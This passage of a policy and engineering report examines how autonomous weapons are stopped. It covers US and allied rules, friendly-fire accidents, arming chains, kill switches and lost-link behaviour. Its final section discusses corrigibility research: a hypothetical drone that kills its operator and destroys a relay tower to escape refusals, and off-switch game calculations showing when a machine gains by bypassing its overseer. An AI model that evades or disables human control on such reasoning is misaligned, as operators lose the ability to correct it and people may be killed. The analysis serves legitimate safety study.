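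The 2023 version has a similar effect, but indirectly. A drone built to choose its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it needs the senior review unless an exemption applies. The reviewers may approve it, as they could have under the old text, so the change may not have affected which drones the Pentagon can buy. But it removed a rule that testers could check by cutting the link and watching what the drone did.

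Neither version requires a working link at all times or human approval for every shot. Even with a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator may select a "specific target group," such as one formation of enemy tanks, and need not approve each missile fired at it.

Under the directive's 2023 glossary, a model of tank is not a specific target group. If an operator tells a drone to attack any T-72 it finds, the drone is choosing the individual tanks, so the directive treats it as autonomous. Such an order is also the most likely to kill allies who drive T-72s.

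### The "governable" principle and its equivalents

The secretary of defense adopted the Pentagon's AI principles in February 2020, and the 2023 directive applies them to weapons. They go a little further than the rule on procedures by requiring AI to be "governable", which means engineers must build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

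This principle might not have covered the Patriot in 2003. The software applied its written criteria and the crew followed their rules, so until the Patriot shot down the Tornado, an observer could reasonably have described all of it as intended behaviour. The principle also applies only to AI, and people disagree about whether hand-written classification rules count as AI.

Under the principle of "governability" in NATO's 2021 AI strategy, allies should be able to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation, when a system shows unintended behaviour. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy for other governments to endorse. The first version closely followed the American wording, but the final version that November made disengaging or deactivating a system an example of how a state might respond.

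On a strict reading, then, the American principle requires an off-switch, whereas an ally could satisfy NATO's principle or the final declaration in some other way, perhaps by confining the faulty system to a smaller area. The practical difference may be slight, since a military that could not turn a weapon off would have trouble arguing that it could respond adequately. None of these texts specifies how quickly a shutdown must take effect or whether it must work without a communications link, and the declaration isn't legally binding.

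British policy does not always require a person to select each target. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which could mean either live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. A drone could therefore choose its own targets within a preset area, if officials judged the limits suitable. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, but ministers declined.

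### Are the requirements vague or flexible?

Critics think the American wording leaves too much discretion to the people who want the weapons. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new directive seemed designed to ease such weapons into the arsenal. Many campaigners want to require "meaningful human control", which they regard as stronger than "appropriate levels" of judgment. But "meaningful" also needs defining. A Patriot operator with one minute and a veto had some control, and people disagree about whether it was meaningful.

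Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. He told Breaking Defense that one aim was clearer language, so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand the directive the same way (*DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, 2023). The two texts mostly support his account, but the revision also dropped the rule on lost communications and widened an exemption, which are more than clarifications.

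Defenders of the flexible wording reply that no single rule can suit every weapon, as the US government has argued in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Requiring a person to approve every shot would leave the ship in the earlier example undefended against a very fast missile. But a drone patrolling for hours can often wait a minute for approval, and a rule loose enough for the ship would let the drone fire without approval even when there was time to get it.

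This is a good argument against a single rule for all weapons, but it doesn't rule out a separate rule for each kind. The 2012 rule on lost communications applied only to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, and it was in force for ten years without disarming any ship. The Pentagon could similarly set a minimum time for a veto wherever the engagement window is long, or a maximum search area for drones. It might have to keep the numbers secret, since an enemy could exploit a known delay, but reviewers and testers would still have specific limits to check.

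### American policy in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force.

Opinions differed on how much should change. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, a summary by lawyers, warned that the American approach could change radically. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a more limited update of the definitions.

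The memorandum itself requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition is looser than the governable principle because it doesn't mention deactivation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, takes this standard to mean that users can cut a system off as soon as it goes wrong. The definition doesn't require that, though it would be a sensible way to apply it.

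The memorandum is much firmer about who may not control the off-switch. The government must ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system its forces depend on, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. Nguyen summarises this as a ban on "kill switches". The memorandum followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

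One safety argument for the ban is that an enemy who broke into the vendor's systems could use the vendor's switch to disarm a battery under attack. But if a vendor discovered that its latest update made a recogniser label a new ally's vehicles as hostile, it could not switch the recogniser off by itself. It would have to persuade the government to act while the weapon remained in use. The ban doesn't affect switches controlled by operators and commanders.

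The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished, a new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, the operator would move from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

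The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine and the official's statement can both be true if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. But the official's assurance goes beyond what the directive requires, and a Patriot in automatic mode already engages targets without anyone's approval, though the official may not have counted the Patriot as AI.

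Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, though the planners wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't pass the legislation.

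The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is about building drones quickly and cheaply, and doesn't mention override or shutdown. The directive would apply to the command as it does to the rest of the department, but it assigns the duties of designing and testing safe weapons to a list of organisations that doesn't include the new command. If Congress lets the command develop its own weapons, as its planners hope, the rewritten directive will need to give it those duties too.

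Congress could also put the requirements into law, as Nguyen recommends for the revised weapons rules, so that the Pentagon could not change them alone. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

### The UN conference of November 2026

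Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but had not settled whether they would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition in asking the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

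The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate, which gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that a majority of countries wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution the month before.

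No treaty currently requires autonomous weapons specifically to have an off-switch. The law of war applies to these weapons, but its rule of distinction separates civilians from combatants, so it does not protect friendly soldiers, who are combatants. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could protect friendly troops as well as civilians. A ban on targeting people would do less to protect a returning pilot, because the Patriot that shot down the Tornado was aiming at what it had classified as a missile.

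## How stop mechanisms are built and how they have failed

A person, a timer or a geographic boundary can trigger a stop command, but the command works only if it reaches the part of the weapon that fires, steers or detonates. Engineers have built stop mechanisms for shells, missiles and rockets for decades, and the ways these mechanisms fail are fairly well known.

### Orders to stop firing

The US Air Force's *POINT DEFENSE OF AIR BASES* (2025), an advisory on protecting airfields, lists weapons control status and fire control orders among air-defence commanders' tools. The status applies before anyone fires and determines what crews may shoot at. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. Weapons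 hold might not have saved the Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003, because the crew believed they were defending themselves.

Fire control orders apply once an engagement is under way. In American usage, "cease fire" means that the crew launches no more missiles but lets those already in the air continue to their targets. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight, if the equipment allows it. Either order works only if someone notices the mistake, the crew can hear the order, and the crew accepts the speaker's authority. Air Force Times reported that neither order came in time in the Gettysburg shootdown.

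Orders are even slower compared with an automatic gun. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships use as a last defence against missiles, fires 3,000 rounds a minute, or 50 a second, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SHIELDING U.S. WARSHIPS*.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri off Faylakah Island. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material used to decoy radar-guided missiles. The Jarrett's Phalanx gun, in automatic mode, fired a burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through a thin metal bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

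The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* calls the incident a malfunction and places it during a real Iraqi missile attack. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, after a British destroyer mistook smoke from a fire ashore for a sign of a missile. If the gun's software treated the chaff as a missile, the gun may have worked as designed, in which case "malfunction" would be the wrong word.

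The Jarrett's crew could have kept the gun out of automatic mode. Neither account mentions an attempt to stop it once it started firing, and a quick burst leaves no time for one. A block on firing towards the Missouri might have prevented the accident, but it would have left the Jarrett less protected against missiles from that side.

On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri used its Phalanx to shoot down a US Navy A-6E that was towing a target for the ship to shoot at. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer rescued them. An inquiry blamed the gunnery officer for ordering fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain for missing the error, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996). A Japanese navy official had first suspected a mechanical problem, according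 to the same newspaper's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996).

According to unofficial details in Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, the target was 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind the aircraft, which was flying at 340 knots. At that speed the target was a little over half a minute behind, so a short wait might have been enough. The crew was evidently supposed to confirm the aircraft's position first, but this stop depended on one officer remembering to do so. The American military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, puts procedures and training near the bottom of its list of remedies, below removing the hazard by design, adding safety devices and adding warnings, in that order.

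### Arming chains

An arming chain keeps a weapon safe until several separate things have happened. The US fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical conditions, at least one of which arises only after launch. In a typical artillery shell, the shock of firing releases one lock and the shell's spin releases another. A shell that falls off a truck is jolted but doesn't spin, so it stays unarmed.

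The benefit of a second lock depends on the two failing independently. Suppose each lock fails open once in 1,000 rough journeys. If the failures are independent, both locks fail together once in a million journeys. But if a single cause, such as a badly made batch of springs, opens both once in 10,000 journeys, the shell arms by accident about a hundred times as often.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one event disables several safeguards at once. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives the Fukushima nuclear plant as an example. The plant had backup generators in case it lost power, and a floodwall. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the power and caused a tsunami that topped the wall and flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators.

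Designers of an autonomous weapon can extend the chain of locks, for example by letting the weapon fire only when it has a commander's key, a valid position inside the permitted area and two different sensors that agree on the target. People can defeat a lock by bypassing it to save time, or by giving an order that unintentionally removes the last one, as happened with the Patriot launchers in April 2003. A fuze's locks also don't protect friendly forces whom the crew has mistakenly targeted, because the shell still accelerates and spins as usual, which arms it.

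### No-fire zones and expiry timers

A no-fire zone prevents a weapon from firing in certain places or directions. A drone compares its own position, or the target's, with a map, and a gun measures where its barrel points. A gun's limit can be set in software or by an end-stop, a solid piece of metal that the mount cannot turn past. A drone's limit fails if jamming or false satellite signals corrupt its position reading, or if the map is out of date. A gun's limit can fail when a part breaks or when the crew uses a mode in which the limit does not apply.

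An anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at a South African army training ground on 12 October 2007. Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, according to the defence minister's account, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). The gun on the far right stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When it fired again, it swung fully left and sent a burst along the line of guns. The soldiers were practising on ground targets, so this was not friendly fire in the strict sense, but it shows the danger of a weapon leaving its permitted arc.

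In the gun's electric mode, a computer kept the barrels within preset boundaries. The battery was using manual mode that day, in which the crew aimed the gun and clamped the barrel in position. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that a board of inquiry found a broken connection between the lever for selecting hand or motor drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

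The case raised suspicions about the gun's computer, but *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police cleared the software. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the end-stops seemed to have been missing. In his view, they would have kept the gun within its arc and disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. Neither Semono nor Engelbrecht reports that the board confirmed this. If Young was right, the gun lacked a simple part that would have worked regardless of what the computer or the clamp did.

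An early Mail & Guardian report, *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), describes an officer who tried and failed to stop the gun. It says the gun fired hundreds of shells, whereas Lekota gave 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Reports of his statement also vary. Engelbrecht gives eight shells in two seconds, and the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives an eighth of a second for the whole burst. The last figure is hard to believe because it implies at least 120 shots a second from one barrel, more than twice the Phalanx's rate. On any of the figures attributed to Lekota, the burst ended before a person could have done much about it.

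An expiry timer stops a weapon after a set period and needs only a clock and a working mechanism. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already requires timers on anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. Under its amended protocol on mines, no more than one in ten of these mines may fail to destroy itself within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that makes it inert, for instance by letting its battery run down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If a tenth of the mines survive the first mechanism, the backup may fail on only one in 100 of those. Letting the battery run down is a good backup because it doesn't require any part to work at the right moment.

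A timer gives less protection the longer it is set to run. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, while the Harpy, a drone that searches for a radar and crashes into it, can stay up for more than two and a half hours. The same fault in recognizing targets is more dangerous in the Harpy because it can search longer and over more ground, making it more likely to come across a friendly radar.

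### Stopping a missile in flight

Launch ranges need a dependable way to stop a test rocket because one that veers off course can threaten a town. A safety officer follows the rocket's predicted impact point on a map. If that point crosses a set line, the officer sends an arming command and then a destruct command, and equipment on the rocket breaks it up or cuts its thrust. RCC 319, the standard shared by American test ranges, calls for duplicate termination equipment that works independently of the rocket's other systems, so a fault in the guidance computer should not disable the destruct mechanism.

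The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches in the United States, asks for a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence in the safety systems of the most hazardous ones. Suppose engineers tried to show this by trial alone. They would need a run of n successes so long that a system with a reliability of only 0.999 would achieve it just 5 percent of the time:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 2,995

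Nobody can fly 3,000 rockets to test their destruct charges. Engineers instead test the components and calculate how the whole system should perform.

A combat missile can have similar equipment. A crew can also abort some missiles more gently, by steering them away from the target. Others home in on a ship's radar beam as it reflects off the target, and they lose the target when the ship turns off the beam. A missile that has switched on its own seeker, like the PAC-3 that hit the F/A-18, no longer needs such a beam. Scharre describes the HARM as fire-and-forget, meaning it needs nothing from its operator after launch.

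It is also much easier to stop a weapon on a test range than in battle. The safety officer knows the planned path, has a limit line already drawn on the map and does not expect anyone to jam the signal. An air-defence crew may have only a few seconds to decide, and its screen may show a friendly jet as a missile. Better destruct charges would not have changed what the crew saw in 2003. A successful abort can also drop wreckage on people below.

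### Remote shutdown and lost links

A weapon that accepted any radio command to shut down would be easy for an enemy to disarm, so designers make it check who sent the command. The sender's equipment combines the command, a running number and a secret key into a short code. The weapon's receiver does the same calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. The running number prevents an enemy from recording a shutdown command and sending it again later. Scharre mentions two hackers who showed in 2015 that they could take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road.

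If stop commands must be authenticated, an operator with an outdated key cannot stop their own drone. Authentication also doesn't protect against a legitimate sender transmitting the wrong command, which is one possible explanation for the US Navy accident that capsized a support boat.

That accident happened on 23 June 2025 in a California harbour, while the boat was towing an uncrewed vessel to a test. A Navy spokesperson told reporters that an "inadvertent command" had started the vessel's engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The vessel accelerated past the boat and overturned it. The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. Marine Link, drawing on Reuters' reporting, cites an unnamed source who blamed software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication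 between the vessel's own systems and external autonomous software.

In its statement, the Navy did not confirm Hehir's figure of three minutes without human control, or say whether the vessel had an emergency stop or whether anyone tried to use one. It did say that everyone involved halted work afterwards for a safety review. A physical break in the starter circuit or fuel line during towing would have made the command harmless, regardless of its source.

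Lost-link behaviour begins when a drone has gone a set time without a signal from its operator. Designers can program it to continue its mission, circle, fly home, land or destroy itself. A short timer may end the mission just because the drone flew behind a hill, but a long one lets it operate unsupervised for longer.

Flying home depends on navigation, and an enemy jamming the link may be jamming navigation too. Flying home can also bring the drone into a base defence zone, the airspace around an air base that the base's short-range weapons cover. According to the US Air Force advisory, these zones have their own entry, exit and IFF procedures. A drone that can't follow them may look like an attacker.

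Crews also have to test stops regularly, because a stop that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a shutdown circuit breaks on average once in 1,000 days. If the crew tests it every 100 days, a break will go unnoticed for about 50 days on average, so the circuit won't work about 5 percent of the time. With a test every 10 days, this falls to about 0.5 percent.

A fault in a safety system can stay hidden, as one did during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. Scharre reports that the operators did not find the closed valve until eight minutes into the accident.

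### When "off" is dangerous

Designers of a stop mechanism first have to choose what state it should leave the weapon in. A gun on a training ground is fairly safe with no power and no ammunition in the barrel. A drone that loses all power crashes, so its stop mechanism should normally disable the weapons and leave the engine and flight controls running.

A stationary boat can also be a hazard. Weeks after the towing accident, officials at another US Navy test were trying to fix a software fault on an idle drone boat when a second drone boat hit it from the side, went over its deck and landed back in the sea, according to a Reuters report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The idle boat might have been safe on its own, but it was in the path of another boat that did not avoid it.

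Switching off a ship's defences can be fatal. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put the ship's Phalanx gun in standby mode at about 9.08 p.m., and the first missile hit at 9.09. In standby the gun did not open fire on its own, so it had little chance of stopping the missiles. Nobody knows whether it would have destroyed them in automatic mode.

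Four years later the Jarrett left its Phalanx in automatic mode, and rounds from the gun hit the Missouri. Neither setting was always safe, so the choice depended on whether a missile or a friendly ship was more likely to be in the line of fire. One compromise is to let the gun track targets but require approval to fire, and to switch to automatic only when an attack is likely. This shortens the time in which the gun can mistakenly fire on its own, but the switch may come too late, as it would have on the Stark if the crew did not see the missile coming.

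### Damage before a stop takes effect

Scharre uses "damage potential" for the harm an autonomous system could do between starting to fail and someone correcting it. He lists what it depends on: the kind of weapon and target, the delay, the speed of engagements, the ammunition carried and the area the weapon can reach. A simplified version counts only attacks:

Attacks before the stop = attacks per second × (time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to act)

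The result can't exceed the number of attacks the weapon has ammunition for. All the numbers in this table are invented. The gun moves to a new target every five seconds. The swarm has 200 single-use drones and makes two attacks a second until they run out.

| | One gun | Swarm of 200 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per second | 0.2 | 2 |
| Time to notice | 6 s | 30 s |
| Time to decide | 4 s | 20 s |
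| Time to transmit | 1 s | 5 s |
| Time to act | 1 s | 5 s |
| Total delay | 12 s | 60 s |
| Attacks before the stop | 2.4 | 120 |

The gun makes two or three attacks before it stops, and the swarm makes 120. The swarm attacks ten times as often, and its operator takes five times as long to stop it, because one strange attack among hundreds is harder to spot and the command has to reach many drones. If a tenth of the targets are friendly, the swarm hits 12 friendly targets.

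Halving the radio transmission time would prevent only 5 of the 120 attacks, while halving the time to notice a problem would prevent 30. An automatic limit can do more than either. If the swarm pauses after every ten attacks until someone confirms that nothing is wrong, no more than ten attacks can go wrong before a person looks. But if the enemy is attacking in force, the defenders may not have time for the pauses.

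The formula leaves out one of the most important delays, the time before anyone can correct the weapon. Scharre imagines four weapons whose seekers all mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. A HARM can hit one wrong target, and its operator can then stop launching more. A Harpy can also hit only one, but its operator may be unable to recall others already in the air. A drone that needs approval before each shot lets its controller reject every wrong target. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles can keep hitting wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

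He adds that a weapon that does not respond to commands hinders friendly forces even if it never fires, because they have to avoid the area as they would a minefield.

### One error in many weapons

Scharre argues that militaries should consider the combined damage that all the identical weapons in use could do, because a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. People may make mistakes more often, but different people in the same situation tend to make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one program could all make the same one at once. Scharre warns that this could lead to "mass fratricide" before anyone can intervene.

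Two forces can have the same average error rate but very different risks of many errors on one day. If each of 1,000 soldiers has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of shooting a friend on any day, the force averages one such shooting a day, and fewer than one day in a million has ten or more. If 1,000 identical drones instead share a flaw that appears on one day in 1,000 and makes every drone attack a friend, the average is still one attack a day, but the attacks come 1,000 at a time.

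Identical machines have failed together in practice. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had missed the problem, although the line's location was well known. The 48 South African guns also shared a design, but their pins, unlike copies of a program, wore at different rates. Wear had sheared the pins on only ten guns, so inspectors could find the weakness before the others failed.

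The Patriot's record in 2003 is some evidence against the most alarming version of this argument. About 60 batteries served in the war but shot down only two friendly aircraft. Shared software causes a mass failure only if the conditions that trigger the flaw arise in many places at once, and a descending jet with a dead transponder was a rare combination. The batteries also had crews, and commanders put the launchers on standby after the first shootdown. Human mistakes are not fully independent either, since Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same system. Scharre's contrast between soldiers and drones is still sound, but the real gap would be smaller than in the example.

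One remedy is to run different programs on different drones. If half of the 200 drones ran a second program without the same flaw, the swarm in the table would make about 60 mistaken attacks before the stop instead of 120. But it is hard to make programs fail differently. In an experiment published in 1986 by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input much more often than chance would explain. Recognisers from different companies could also share a weakness if all were trained on image libraries that lacked a new ally's vehicles. Two programs also need more testing than one, and their operators have to learn how both behave.

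Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if the update is faulty. A force installs it on a few weapons, watches them, and extends it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If 20 of the 200 drones flew first, they would make a tenth as many attacks as all 200, or 12 in the 60 seconds before the stop. The other 180 would stay on the ground until engineers had found the fault.

Staged deployment catches a fault only if the first group meets the conditions that trigger it. A pair of F-22s sent ahead across the Pacific would have revealed the date-line fault, but years of flying over the United States would not. In war there may also be little time to deploy in stages. After the accident in 2007, the South African army stopped firing all its 35 mm guns until it knew the cause, according to People's Assembly, but an army under attack might have to keep using a flawed weapon because it had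 no other.

An enemy can also undermine a staged release. Scharre points out that an enemy will look for ways to hack a weapon, feed it false data or exploit its predictable behaviour. An enemy who found a flaw during the first stage would have good reason to wait to exploit it until the whole force was using the software.

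## Whether a goal-seeking system would let itself be stopped

Engineers who design a stop mechanism usually assume that the weapon will not act to defeat it. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that acted to defeat its operator's control. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites and missed out on them when the operator refused a strike, so it killed the operator. Its trainers then deducted points for that, so it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

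The test apparently never took place. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He still considered the outcome plausible. The War Zone pointed out that Air Force headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida, but his correction makes a hidden test unlikely.

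Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of misbehaviour. The AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

### Why removing the operator could pay

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator refuses three of the attacks. The drone scores 70 if it obeys and 100 if nobody can refuse. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator would cut the score for doing so to 50, which is less than the drone would get by obeying. But it could still score 100 by destroying the tower that transmits the operator's orders, because that carries no penalty.

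Destroying the tower helps the drone only if it may fire when it receives no reply. If it needs approval for each attack, it can get no more approvals and earns no more points. Hamilton said the operator gave the final decision, which sounds like a human in the loop, but his drone must also have had some way to fire without an answer. The War Zone asked whether the drone could rewrite its own limits. A simpler possibility is lost-link behaviour that lets the drone continue its mission when contact fails.

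The War Zone also asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks, for instance with a no-fire zone. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that penalties encourage a capable system to look for harmful actions that the penalties don't cover. In Hamilton's story, attacking the tower was such an action. They are also wary of blocks, because a clever enough system might find a way around those too. For a drone with only a few possible actions, though, a no-fire zone around the operator and the tower might well be enough.

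An attack on the operator would be an unintended engagement. The drone would not be aiming at an enemy, so the attack would not fit the usual definition of friendly fire, and better target identification would not prevent it.

### The off-switch game

Hamilton's drone scores points by fixed rules, so a refusal can only lower its score. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine that tries to produce the outcome a person values most. The machine has only a rough estimate of what the person values, so a refusal gives it useful information.

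The machine moves first and can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off has a value of zero. The person knows whether the action is good, but the machine can only estimate how likely that is.

Suppose a target has a 70 percent chance of being an enemy and a 30 percent chance of being a friend. Attacking an enemy is worth +10, and attacking a friend is worth −20. The numbers in this example are invented.

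| Machine's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack without asking | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) | 1 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
| Defer to a judge who errs 20% of the time | 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.2 × (−20) | 4.4 |
| Defer to an operator who approves everything | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) | 1 |

Deferring to a perfect judge is worth more than attacking because the judge stops the bad attacks and allows the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

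A system can still gain by deferring to a judge who sometimes makes mistakes. If the judge errs with probability e, whether the target is an enemy or a friend, deferring has an expected value of 7 − 13e. This is above 1, the expected value of firing without asking, as long as the judge is wrong less than about 46 percent of the time.

The value of deferring to an operator depends on the kind of errors the operator makes as well as the error rate. An operator who approves every attack is right 70 percent of the time, yet deferring to that operator is worth no more than attacking without asking, because the answer is the same for every target. An operator who was also wrong 30 percent of the time, but equally likely to misjudge a friend or an enemy, would make deferring worth 3.1. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was close to the first case, since it had little information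 beyond the computer's symbol.

The original game has no penalty for waiting, but one is easy to add. Deferring to the judge who errs 20 percent of the time is worth 4.4, which is 3.4 more than attacking without asking, so deferring is better only if the delay reduces its value by less than 3.4. If each second of waiting subtracted 0.2, the machine should wait at most 17 seconds for this judge, or 30 seconds for a perfect one. After that, a machine designed entirely to serve its operator would do better to bypass the operator.

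Greater confidence has a similar effect. Suppose the machine raises its estimate that the target is an enemy from 70 to 95 percent. Attacking is now worth 8.5, while deferring to the judge who errs 20 percent of the time is worth 7.4, because most of that judge's refusals would now stop good attacks. If the estimate is right, bypassing the judge is better on average. If the machine is overconfident and the true figure is still 70 percent, it gives up an option worth 4.4 for one worth 1. A badly calibrated recogniser could therefore lead the machine to bypass the off-switch as well as misidentify the target.

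Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that machines should sometimes overrule people. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off-switch. They also do not recommend making a machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions. In their simulations, this problem got worse when the machine had more actions to choose from.

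Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any set of beliefs and to people who err more often in one direction than the other. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises treating a person who errs as someone seeking the worst result. It adds that people can have several aims they cannot compare on one scale. For example, an officer weighing a patrol's safety against the success of an attack may have no single number for a machine to estimate.

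The argument for deferring also weakens if the machine can learn what it needs in another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it might then disable its off-switch, gather the information and decide for itself. A drone, for instance, might fly closer to the target and look again. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that a machine with a wrong model of how people make decisions may refuse to defer even when deferring would help those people.

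The most basic condition for a machine to let itself be stopped is that it already aims to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls meeting this condition a difficult open problem. Hamilton's drone did not meet it, because the drone earned points whether or not the operator wanted the site destroyed.

### Learning without avoiding interruption

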